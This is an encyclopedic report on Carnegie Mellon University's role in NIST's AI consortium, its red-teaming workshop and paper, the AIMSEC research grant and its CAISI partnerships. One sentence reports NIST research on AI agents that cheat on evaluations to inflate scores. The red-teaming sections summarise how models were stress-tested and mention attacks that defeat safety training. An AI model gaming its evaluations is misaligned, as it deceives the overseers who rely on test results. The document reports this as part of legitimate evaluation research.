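# Carnegie Mellon University's membership in the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

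## What the consortium is and what membership means

Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), in Pittsburgh, has belonged since February 2024 to a consortium that works on how to test and measure artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, runs the consortium. CMU's best documented work with NIST takes place outside the consortium, especially through AIMSEC, a joint research centre. CMU announced in September 2024 that NIST had funded the centre with $6 million.

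NIST called the consortium the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) until May 2026 and has called it the NIST AI Consortium since. CMU is on the first member list, which NIST published in February 2024 (NIST, 2024), and on the list NIST updated on October 20, 2026.

### NIST and the measurement of AI

NIST dates from 1901. It keeps the official US time with atomic clocks, and many people credit it with setting the country's standards for encryption, cellular networks and the internet (The National, 2026). Much of its work is metrology, the study of how to measure a property so that results are valid, repeatable and comparable.

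AI lacks the long-settled measurement methods that exist for length and time. Nobody has a unit for "trustworthiness" or "reasoning", so testers have to choose tasks that stand in for the property and justify their choice. A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions. One remedy is to test on data that developers do not have. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform NIST opened in July 2026, grades models on exclusive data. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) described its research on AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) that try to cheat on standard evaluations to get higher scores. It also warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model holds up against an attacker who adapts.

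NIST's main document on AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, with four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out the context and the risks), Measure (assess those risks) and Manage (act on them). Measure depends on tests that in many cases did not exist. NIST acknowledged this when it founded the consortium, writing that organisations could not use the framework without specific improvements in the ability to evaluate and validate AI systems.

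### The executive order of 2023 and the founding

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. NIST (2023) listed its tasks under the order three days later: a generative AI companion to the AI RMF, guidance on authenticating content and watermarking AI output, guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and test environments for AI systems. The government set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST to carry out these tasks. NIST (2024) described the institute's task as developing "the testing, evaluations and guidelines" for safe AI innovation. The consortium was meant to connect the institute with outside expertise.

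NIST opened the consortium to applicants on November 2, 2023 with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, where the notice has the citation 88 FR 75276. In that notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency gave the consortium nine lines of work:

- guidelines, tools and methods that could help industry standards evolve
- guidance and benchmarks for finding and evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm
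- secure development practices for generative AI
- testing environments
- methods and skills for privacy-preserving machine learning and for red-teaming, meaning structured testing that looks for flaws in a system by acting as an adversary would
- tools for authenticating digital content
- criteria for AI workforce skills
- the study of how people make sense of AI and engage with it
- guidance on how the various parties in an AI system's life cycle depend on one another

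The consortium had more than 200 member organisations when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced its launch on February 8, 2024. NIST placed it under the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and called it the "largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date". Members included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, the Center for AI Safety and many universities. In *CMU Advances Trustworthy AI as Part of AI Safety Institute Consortium*, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) presented its entry as support for trustworthy and safe AI.

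### How an organisation becomes a member

Only organisations can join. An applicant first sends NIST a letter of interest describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST selects from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It asks applicants to leave out proprietary information because it will not treat anything in a letter as proprietary.

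NIST then screens the applicant under internal procedures. An applicant that passes signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which an outside organisation does research with a federal agency. NIST may use another kind of agreement to admit organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA, an exception it also stated in its original *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*.

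The CRADA must name the institution and, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, every individual who contributes. This includes people who help informally or briefly, and people who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. One of those named is the principal investigator, who is the main contact for research. A new team member cannot begin until both sides have signed an amendment naming that person. A university with several thousand staff therefore takes part in the consortium only through a short list of people. The public member list contains no personal names.

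Members must contribute something to the consortium. In 2023 NIST expected technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas, including AI metrology, red-teaming, psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities) and economic analysis. It also asked for models, data or products, infrastructure to support projects, and space to host researchers and workshops. NIST did not promise to use what it received, and warned applicants that it "cannot guarantee that all submissions will be utilized". A university can therefore be a member even if its team seldom attends meetings or submits nothing, and NIST may publish something quite different from what a team submits.

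Membership does not bring federal funding, NIST's endorsement or regulatory power. The statute behind CRADAs allows a federal laboratory to provide its partner with staff, equipment and facilities, but not funds. VentureBeat reported that members paid an annual fee of $1,000 in 2024. The current agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a fixed text, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product or service used. The consortium works on methods, guidance and draft standards, and the framework it was founded to support is voluntary.

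### The working groups of 2024

NIST divided the members among five working groups. White, Malaika and colleagues listed them by number for the LF AI & Data Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that joined in the same month as CMU and placed people in all five:

1. Risk management for generative AI
2. Synthetic content
3. Capability evaluations
4. Red-teaming
5. Safety and security

The second name should use NIST's term, "synthetic content", which means text, images, sound or video that AI has produced. This fits the executive order's request for guidance on watermarking. White, Malaika and colleagues give the name as "Synthetic Data", which usually means artificial data for training models.

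In December 2024 the members, by then more than 290, met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes their presentations. One covered a voluntary reporting template that organisations could use to share data and analysis on how they manage risk. The template belonged to the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), the companion to the AI RMF that the executive order had called for. Another presentation covered the risk that someone might use a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, to help make chemical or biological weapons. Its takeaways covered how to assess a model's capabilities, model the threat and design the evaluation. Members also reported on safeguards for models offered as an online service, where the difficulty is preventing deliberate misuse by users.

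NIST published these topics without naming the presenters or their institutions, so nobody can tell from this account alone which member did the work. The account includes no more than a line or two of results from each presentation.

### From AISI to CAISI, and a new name for the consortium

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this did not in itself abolish AISI, but judged in February that the institute was "effectively done for anyway". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a later addition to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By March 2026 CAISI was evaluating American and foreign models for general capabilities and for uses that bear on national security,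 and its stated aims included spreading AI through the US economy and tracking competition with China.

The consortium changed more slowly. In July 2025 the White House issued America's AI Action Plan, whose more than 90 recommended policy actions included having NIST convene the consortium to establish a new measurement science for AI. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium as upcoming. On May 29, 2026, it announced the new name and scope and called for new members in a second Federal Register notice (91 FR 32007). NIST (2026) based the change on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Trump's executive order 14179 of January 2025, and the Action Plan. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment to their CRADA.

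Six task groups replaced the five working groups. The three closest to evaluation differ a good deal in what they are meant to produce.

The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft Task Group works on standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. NIST and outside contributors make a preliminary text, or "zero draft", as thorough as they can, and NIST then gives it to the private organisations that write technical standards. Those organisations follow their own process and may change the text, so a member's suggestion becomes part of a standard only if both NIST and the standards organisation keep it. NIST had begun this work as a pilot before the reorganisation. By March 2026 it had published two outlines for public comment, one on TEVV and one on documenting datasets and models, and full drafts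 were the next step.

The Annotation for AI Risks & Validity Task Group is to develop a tool kit for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory that helps organisations evaluate their systems and judge the good and bad effects of using them. Annotation here means that people label records of what a system did according to an agreed scheme, for instance by marking which answers were harmful or false. Validity means that the resulting score reflects the property the evaluator wanted to measure.

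The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods Task Group is meant to collect gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of AI evaluation from organisations of different types and sectors, and rank them by priority. The result will probably be a research agenda.

One of the other three groups prepares standard templates, or "cards", for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests. Another, BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), works with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on problems in language models that intelligence analysts might use. These problems are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. The third is the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which NIST carried over from the old consortium.

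NIST described the consortium's research as "ongoing" in the May notice, but there had evidently been a lull, because in the July FAQs NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". By then, its technology partnerships office had sent draft amendments to all original members with active CRADAs. The membership has also shrunk, from more than 290 in December 2024 to about 190 entries on the list of October 20, 2026. The list includes no explanation for the drop, but some organisations may not have signed the amendment.

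That October NIST also replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to make this change in September 2026. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the order defines SI as whatever US law already covers under the term AI. So when NIST now invites organisations to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence", it means AI systems in general.

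### The loss of the word "safety"

NIST said the new name reflected the group's "newly expanded goals". It wanted the consortium to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. The consortium's aims now included an "AI evaluation ecosystem", investment in science that relies on AI, and wider use of American AI systems. NIST also presented the change as a step in carrying out its own technology strategy and the Action Plan. Before either document appeared, the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation.

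In *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the news site FedScoop treated the renaming as part of a trend away from safety that had begun with AISI. NIST's wording supports this. It described the consortium's purpose in nearly the same sentence in 2023 and 2026, about a new measurement science that would identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". In 2023 the techniques were meant to promote the development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI, but by 2026 this had been shortened to "the development and use of AI".

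The list of expertise that NIST expects from members has changed in the same direction. By October 2026, NIST had removed seven of the 17 areas it listed in 2023: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods. It had added one, security vulnerabilities, and kept all the areas closest to pure measurement, such as metrology, TEVV and psychometrics.

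Much of what researchers would call safety evaluation can go on under the new task group headings. Work on chemical and biological misuse continues, BENGAL has bias in its name and also covers attacks on models, and the annotation group exists to assess risks. But synthetic content no longer has its own group.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* raised the further objection that the consortium's work had been unclear because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The objection applies under both presidents, but it is slightly too strong, because the founding notice listed nine lines of work and there is a published account of the 2024 plenary. Still, that account is only a few paragraphs long, which is little evidence of what a body with almost 300 members was doing. NIST wrote in 2023 that the consortium's work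 would be "open and transparent", but its current page for applicants offers the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members.

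## Carnegie Mellon's part in the consortium's work

CMU announced its entry into the consortium in February 2024 with statements from four senior officials. One was Ramayya Krishnan, then dean of the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy. He was also faculty director of the Block Center for Technology and Society, which ran most of CMU's early AI work with NIST, and a member of the Commerce Department's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Krishnan said that safe AI needed research across several disciplines, and described the consortium as a platform for conversations among them. Theresa Mayer, the vice president for research, said CMU would work with its federal partners to keep a "human-centered focus" in developing AI tools.

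Two other deans were more specific about what CMU could offer. Martial Hebert, of the School of Computer Science, said that the difficulty of evaluating and certifying AI was holding back its use in safety-critical applications, and pointed to CMU's experience in building reliable systems. Bill Sanders, of the College of Engineering, said CMU could develop methods to certify that systems run by AI do what they are meant to do, "and nothing else". The consortium cannot certify systems, since NIST does not evaluate commercial products there, but its work does include methods for assessing them.

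Hebert also said the consortium would tackle the problem "through a team spanning engineering, computer science and public policy". He probably meant a CMU team, since the three fields match the colleges of the three deans who spoke, but he may have meant the whole consortium. Carnegie Mellon did not name the team's members, its principal investigator or any working group the university would join.

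The rest of the announcement described relevant work that CMU was already doing outside the consortium. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre that CMU runs, had set up a team to respond to AI security incidents. It was also coordinating a pilot with the Defense Department on how far the military can trust particular AI systems. The Block Center was advising Pennsylvania's state government on generative AI and helping NIST put the AI RMF into practice.

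Other members gave more detail. Pappas (2024), in *Danaë Metaxa to Represent Penn in the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium*, reported that the University of Pennsylvania chose Metaxa, a computer scientist who studies how to audit algorithms from the outside, as its representative. Blumenthal, in *USC Viterbi Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, reported that the University of Southern California (USC) put Yolanda Gil of its Information Sciences Institute in charge of its participation. LF AI & Data had people in all five working groups. The consulting firm Booz Allen said it would start with capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The University of South Dakota, which is much smaller than CMU, gave the fullest statement. In *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, it named KC Santosh, who chairs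 its computer science department, as principal investigator and listed the four groups he would work in.

Most of these were statements of intent, and a press release about a new representative doesn't show what that person later did. But an outsider with a representative's name can look for it in the acknowledgements of a NIST document or write to that person and ask, and CMU's announcement doesn't include one.

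### From membership to influence

Carnegie Mellon is a member of the consortium, which helps NIST write guidance, but membership alone does not show that the university has shaped federal guidance. It would have done so only if people from CMU took part and contributed something that changed what NIST wrote.

CMU's membership is certain, because NIST and CMU have both published it.

Participation would mean that CMU staff joined a group or attended its meetings. A member's CRADA must name a principal investigator, so CMU presumably has one, but neither CMU nor NIST seems to have published the name. They also don't seem to have named anyone from CMU or the SEI as a member of a working group or task group, or as an attendee at the December 2024 plenary. The company BABL AI did publicise its consultant's attendance, in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI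 Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024).

No consortium output seems to carry a CMU name, and NIST credited none of the presenters at the plenary. A dataset, test method or draft text that CMU gave to the consortium would be evidence of a contribution. CMU's letter of interest must have described what it planned to contribute, but CMU does not appear to have published the letter.

Showing that CMU influenced a NIST text would require an acknowledgement, a citation attached to a particular passage, or a change between drafts that followed a CMU comment. The Generative AI Profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for generative models, is the obvious text to check because consortium members worked on a reporting template for it. In the Profile, NIST thanked eight staff and guest researchers by name, along with its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open online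 forum. It mentioned the consortium only in a general paragraph about the agency's AI work. A CMU researcher could have influenced the Profile through the forum or NIST's public requests for comment without CMU belonging to the consortium.

The public evidence therefore supports only CMU's membership. It does not show that CMU was inactive, since NIST's account of the plenary does not discuss any other member either.

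### The red-teaming workshop of February 2024

CMU's best documented work on one of the consortium's subjects is a workshop it held in late February 2024, about two weeks after the consortium's launch. Biden's executive order had given NIST until July 26 to produce guidelines on red-teaming generative AI. CMU wrote on the event's web page, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI*, that the aim was "to discuss and shape these guidelines". Two CMU bodies, the Block Center and the K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies, hosted the workshop and published a white paper under the same title in March.

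Elham Tabassi of NIST, whom AISI appointed chief technology officer that month, opened by describing how the agency holds listening sessions, condenses what it hears, turns the results into measurement standards and then helps people use them. According to the white paper, the consortium's subcommittees were to help NIST with several of its tasks under the executive order, including the guidelines for red-teaming.

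Hoda Heidari, a CMU professor who works on the ethics of computing and helped organise the event, then questioned whether anyone knew what red-teaming was. The executive order's definition did not settle who should do the testing, with what resources, or what should happen to the results. Her group had examined public reports on six exercises in the technology industry. In Carnegie Mellon University's summary of her talk, the exercises had little in common:

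- Nearly all the attention went to language models, though image generators and other kinds of generative AI were also in use.
- The target was often as vague as "harmful" behaviour. Organisers may leave it vague so that testers explore widely, but testers can respond by going for whatever is easiest to find.
- Some teams consisted of subject experts, some of members of the public, and some of other language models.
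- Some organisations ran a single round. Others used the results of one round to decide what to test in the next.
- Some published examples of what they found, while others considered their findings too sensitive.
- Many did not explain how they fixed the problems, or whether the fixes worked.

Heidari proposed that guidelines should require organisers to settle a set of points. One is the threat model, a description of the attacker or danger the exercise is supposed to represent.

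| Stage | What organisers should settle |
|---|---|
| Before | Which model or wider system they are testing, in which version and with which safeguards; the threat model; the vulnerability they are looking for; how they will judge success; who is on the team, and why |
| During | How much time and computing power the team has, and whether a real attacker would have as much; what instructions it receives; what access it has to the model; which methods and AI tools it may use |
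| After | Who can see and verify the report; whether the exercise met the criteria for success; whether work on fixing the problems will follow |

Heidari's points help readers judge whether red-teaming results can be compared. Suppose one company gives volunteers an hour each with the public version of its model, and another gives chemists a month with a version that has no safeguards. The number of flaws each team finds is weak evidence of which model is safer. If both companies recorded Heidari's points, a reader could at least see that the results are not comparable. The criteria do not include a scoring method, and Heidari warned against treating red-teaming as a substitute for a full programme of risk management.

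Three panels followed, with speakers from CMU, Stanford, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The speakers disagreed on whether red-teaming must be adversarial or can include any search for flaws. Some worried about the psychological effect on testers of reading extreme material. One proposal was to create an organisation where people could report AI problems, modelled on the computer emergency response teams that handle software security flaws. Another was to sort systems by risk and test them in the field before and after release.

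The white paper ends with five conclusions: red-teaming needs a working definition; researchers and companies should move towards common standards for it; the make-up of the team matters; testers should examine the whole system as well as its parts; and market forces and regulation will affect how companies practise it. These conclusions are sensible but very general, and a NIST drafter would have found more to use in Heidari's list.

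### The paper behind the workshop

Heidari's talk drew on *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). All five authors were at CMU, including Anusha Sinha at the SEI. Feffer posted the first version on January 29, 2024, ten days before the Commerce Department announced the consortium's members.

The six exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's first two Claude models, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They are now mainly useful as a record of how companies tested models in 2023 and earlier. The paper attributes many of the differences in results to who was on the teams. Organisers usually gave crowdsourced testers limited time and only a public interface, so these testers concentrated on attacks that worked quickly and may have left harder ones untested. Experts had more time, and sometimes a version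 of the model without safeguards. Language models that tested themselves relied on classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive text, which cover only certain kinds of offence.

Reporting was just as uneven. Examples of harmful behaviour were public for only three of the six exercises, including one whose organisers released all 38,961 attacks. Companies tended to disclose what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts.

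Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming is useful as a broad label for many kinds of testing, but that offering it as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much. They also turned their findings into a question bank that largely matches Heidari's criteria and adds some harder questions, such as how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible for making the fixes. Their evidence for the charge of theater is limited because they found their cases by searching public reports, and they acknowledged that companies may do more in private. Their argument is stronger as a criticism of what companies tell regulators and the public than of how well companies test.

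### Whether NIST used the work

This was CMU's own work, which it offered to NIST. Two CMU bodies convened the workshop, and CMU put the recordings on YouTube. The workshop did resemble a consortium meeting, since NIST sent a speaker and the employers of all the other outside speakers were represented on the consortium's first member list. But in its news report on the event, *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI*, the university gave the executive order as the reason for the workshop and did not mention the consortium. The white paper describes the consortium as part of NIST's plans and does not present the workshop as a consortium activity.

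NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists the paper by Feffer and colleagues in its bibliography and links to it on the page where the discussion of red-teaming ends. That discussion sorts red teams into the general public, experts, a combination of the two, and humans working with AI. The paper sorts them into crowdsourced teams, experts and language models, and these categories are similar enough that they may have influenced NIST's. The discussion includes nothing like the bank of questions, and NIST did not cite the white paper. The paper was public before CMU's membership was, so the citation is evidence that NIST reads CMU's research, but not evidence about the consortium.

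A better test is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. AISI wrote it partly in response to the executive order's instruction on red-teaming, which had also prompted the workshop. None of its 111 endnotes refers to the white paper or to Feffer and colleagues. The draft does cite a 2023 paper on attacks that defeat a model's safety training, which Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of CMU wrote with several others. Both men spoke at the workshop, but their paper came out before the consortium existed.

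Tabassi attended the workshop in person, and what she heard there could have influenced NIST's guidance without being cited, but no public evidence links it to any of the guidance's wording. Several of the same CMU researchers returned to the subject in an SEI report in July 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)* lists that report among the joint centre's publications.

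### Why the public record is thin

Part of the explanation is that NIST gives the complete list of activities only to members, so an outsider cannot check which projects exist or who works on them. The amended CRADA of 2026 also limits members' public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph. Members may repost NIST's announcements. To publish something like an op-ed, they must send the draft to the consortium's staff, who clear it with NIST's press office. NIST has warned that it will "take appropriate action" against members who go beyond these limits.

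These limits cannot explain why so little is known about CMU's part in 2024. Penn, South Dakota and BABL AI all named the people involved that year, and none of them seems to have been penalized for it, so CMU was apparently free to do the same.

NIST has not given its reasons for the rule, but several are plausible. Many consortium members are companies, and a company could use its membership to suggest that the government has approved its product. People might mistake early results for NIST's settled view. Some of the work concerns chemical and biological weapons, where careless disclosure could cause harm. Companies may also be more willing to describe their failures if other members cannot repeat them in public.

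The rule is harder for a university to accept, because academics are expected to say what they work on and take responsibility for it under their own names. A professor who thinks a task group has chosen a poor method may need a government press office to clear any article saying so. It is unclear whether the rule covers scientific papers, because the FAQs mention only op-eds as an example and NIST offers its CRADA template only to qualifying applicants. Taken literally, the rule would have prevented CMU's own announcement of February 2024, in which Krishnan, Mayer and Hebert all said more about the consortium than the approved paragraph allows.

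A narrower rule could meet most of NIST's likely concerns by forbidding claims of endorsement and protecting sensitive results, while still letting members name their representatives and task groups. Outsiders could then tell an active member from one that only signed the agreement.

### The member lists of 2024 and 2026

The first list, from February 2024, has 225 entries. The list that NIST updated in October 2026 has 190, including one federal agency. The true number of organisations is a little lower, because Duquesne University and two campuses of the State University of New York each appear more than once. The consortium has shrunk by about a third since December 2024, when it had more than 290 members. It has probably lost a larger share of its original members, since NIST has been inviting new organisations to join.

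CMU is on the 2026 list, as are Penn, South Dakota and LF AI & Data. Several organisations on NIST's 2024 list are missing from it, including Stanford, Princeton, New York University, USC, the University of Pittsburgh, Hugging Face, Booz Allen and BABL AI.

NIST has not said whether every organisation on the list has signed the amended CRADA. If NIST removed those that did not sign, CMU has signed and the limits on public statements apply to it. If the list shows every organisation with an active agreement, CMU's amendment may still be unsigned.

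## The joint research centre and CMU's other agreements with NIST

CMU was working with NIST on AI before the consortium existed. Some CMU faculty helped develop the AI RMF, and in July 2023, six months after NIST released the framework, the Block Center and NIST held a two-day workshop at CMU on how organisations could use it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*, the organisers included three CMU professors, Rayid Ghani, Jodi Forlizzi and Hoda Heidari. Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, spoke for the agency. Afterwards the Block Center offered seed money to CMU teams that wanted to pursue research ideas from the event.

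### The white paper of November 2023

The AI RMF is general by design, so a bank or a county has to work out for itself which risks matter and how to measure them. Participants spent the first day on possible uses of the framework in finance, labour, healthcare, local government and the non-profit sector. Working "in coordination with" NIST, six faculty and staff members wrote up the results in the Block Center's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*.

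One of their cases is homeless services in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's Department of Human Services had 800 beds for nearly 1,000 homeless people, and used data and AI tools to help decide who got one. Its earlier model relied on what people reported about themselves and on an old data system that staff struggled to use. In 2020 the department began a new approach with more advanced data capabilities, meant to improve the mental and physical health of the people it sheltered. Outside evaluators review the model for fairness, staff monitor it regularly, and human operators remain part of the process.

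These safeguards address different failures. A model that relies on self-reporting can rank someone too low because they did not mention an illness, and one that relies on existing records can do the same to someone who rarely sees a doctor. A fairness review can find such errors if they fall more heavily on one group, and a caseworker may catch one in an individual case.

The white paper presents the fairness review and the role of human operators as examples of the Govern function, though the review fits at least as well under Measure. It gives no figures for how accurately either model identified need, what the reviewers found, or how often staff overruled the tool. The county also began its new approach about three years before the AI RMF came out. The case therefore illustrates the framework's recommendations but is not evidence that using the framework improves decisions.

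Other cases describe problems that nobody had yet solved. Hotel software assigned rooms to housekeepers without considering their safety or seniority. A tool for monitoring city roads tended to recommend repairs in the wealthiest neighbourhoods, and its developers refused to share their code. The white paper draws four themes from the workshop:

- **Socio-technical evaluation.** Evaluators should study a system together with the people who use it and the people it affects. Developers need ways to explain its likely effects to those people and to make use of feedback that does not come in a standard form.
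- **Public procurement.** Governments often buy finished AI products whose workings the seller keeps secret. Their contracts could require sellers to demonstrate how they manage risk.
- **Public engagement.** People who do not consider themselves "tech savvy" should have a say as well. Participants demonstrated role-playing exercises, comic-strip storyboards, a card exercise about values, and a web tool for evaluations by communities.
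- **Education and training.** Workers at every level need practical training, and experts should use less confusing terminology.

Procurement is the most practical of the four themes because a contract could require a company to follow an otherwise voluntary framework. But none of the themes includes a test or a metric.

### The founding of AIMSEC

The CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC) works mainly on tests and metrics. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on September 24, 2024, and NIST funded it with $6 million from its Measurement Science and Engineering Research Grant Program. The centre is university-wide but based in Heinz College. Ramayya Krishnan, then the college's dean, became the centre's lead research coordinator and is now its research director.

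The Block Center listed three goals for AIMSEC: to advance the science of evaluating and reducing AI risks, to check its evaluation methods with partners from universities, industry and the public sector, and to put those methods into practice. AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* mentions software toolkits and training for the third. Ghani and Heidari, who helped organise the 2023 workshop, are among the faculty guiding the centre.

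Carnegie Mellon University expected four existing units to coordinate with AIMSEC:

- the Block Center
- the Foundation and Language Model (FLAME) Center, whose faculty specialise in evaluating generative AI
- the National Center for Calibrated Trust, Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Defense Department funds at the SEI
- the SEI's AI Security Incident Response Team

The grant description gives a more specific research plan. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data, lists it as *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*. CMU planned to classify the threats to large language models and build a set of attacks for testing new models. It also planned robustness measures that better reflect how well a model withstands realistic attacks. Another project concerned memorisation, in which a model stores parts of its training data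 and may later reveal them. The researchers wanted mathematically provable protection for confidential information, even if the model's answers became less exact. They also wanted better definitions of alignment, correctness and intent, to help decide whether a generative system suits its intended use.

### The money and the end date

The award, number 60NANB24D231, ran from October 1, 2024 to October 1, 2026. By October 4, 2024, NIST had obligated (committed to pay) the full $6 million. HigherGov has no figure for how much CMU has received. CMU did not plan to pass any of the money on to other institutions through subawards.

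HigherGov lists the grant as "ongoing", but the entry dates from October 2024, so it is poor evidence of the grant's status after its end date. AIMSEC was still active in late October 2026, when it held a workshop with Microsoft Research. NIST may have extended the award, or CMU may be running the centre on other funds. Neither NIST nor CMU seems to have announced an extension.

The grant probably did not come from the Information Technology Laboratory, although much of NIST's AI research takes place there. The laboratory's list of awards for that year, NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs FY24 Financial Assistance Awards*, includes CMU only for a $100,000 project on a source of entangled photons. The laboratory also expected to spend no more than $500,000 a year on any one project. The office of the Associate Director for Laboratory Programs is a likelier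 source. According to the call for applications, NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2024), that office could give a project up to $5 million a year and included AI among its fields.

### How AIMSEC differs from the consortium

CMU receives federal money for AIMSEC through a grant. It belongs to the consortium under a CRADA, which cannot provide federal money. The AIMSEC grant went to CMU alone for a public research plan, whereas the consortium has many members and CMU's intended contribution to it is not public.

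HigherGov classes the AIMSEC award as a project grant, despite the word "cooperative" in the centre's name. Under the same programme, NIST also offers cooperative agreements, in which its staff generally help carry out the approved work. NIST researchers may still work with AIMSEC, whose *Our Approach* lists collaboration with NIST's technical staff as an aim, but the type of award does not by itself show that they do. NIST also excludes work whose main purpose is to provide products or services for the government's direct use, so AIMSEC's job is research rather than testing for the government on request.

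NIST placed the consortium under AISI, but wrote that AIMSEC would support the NIST AI Innovation Lab, part of its research on AI measurement and guidelines. Neither NIST nor CMU mentioned AISI or the consortium when announcing AIMSEC. An AIMSEC paper is therefore not a consortium output, even if its author also represents CMU in the consortium.

### Carnegie Mellon as a CAISI partner

CMU seems to have another agreement with NIST, but almost nothing about it is public. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST sorted CAISI's partnerships by type. Leading AI developers had signed memoranda of understanding that let CAISI test models before and after release. A separate row, headed "CRADAs and DTAs", listed CMU with the University of Illinois, Scale AI, the research organisations RAND and CSIS, METR, which tests AI agents, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. NIST listed the consortium's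 290-plus members as another group, which suggests that CMU has an agreement separate from its consortium membership.

According to NIST, these agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and to proprietary data that helps it track how AI spreads through the economy. CAISI can also share benchmarks it has improved. NIST did not say which partner provides what, or whether Carnegie Mellon has a CRADA or a DTA (which NIST did not define, but is probably a "data transfer agreement"). The "Carnegie Mellon" entry could also refer to the SEI, which the university runs. It is unlikely to refer to the AIMSEC grant, because a grant is not a CRADA and presumably not a DTA.

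Two other CAISI partners have better documented agreements. NIST's *Announcement* describes a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computation, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping the data, models or benchmarks confidential. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that resulted from Scale AI's CRADA. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate and usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

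Scale's agreement dates from February 2025, and DualChem came out 20 months later. Carnegie Mellon's agreement may likewise have produced work that is not yet public. But neither NIST nor CMU seems to have published the agreement or a notice of it, so its subject is unknown.

By late October 2026, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November request for comments on a draft, uses the new name.

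| | Consortium membership | AIMSEC | CAISI partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement | CRADA | Grant | CRADA or DTA |
| Federal money for CMU | None | $6 million | None if a CRADA; otherwise unknown |
| Part of NIST | AISI, at the founding | AI Innovation Lab | CAISI |
| What CMU is to do | Not public | Public research plan | Not public |

### Whether CMU can judge NIST's methods freely

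CMU researchers study how to evaluate AI, so they are well placed to critique NIST's guidance on the subject. But their ties to NIST could make them less critical than they should be. Some of these ties predate the grant. CMU faculty helped develop the AI RMF, so a CMU review of the framework would partly be a review of CMU's own work.

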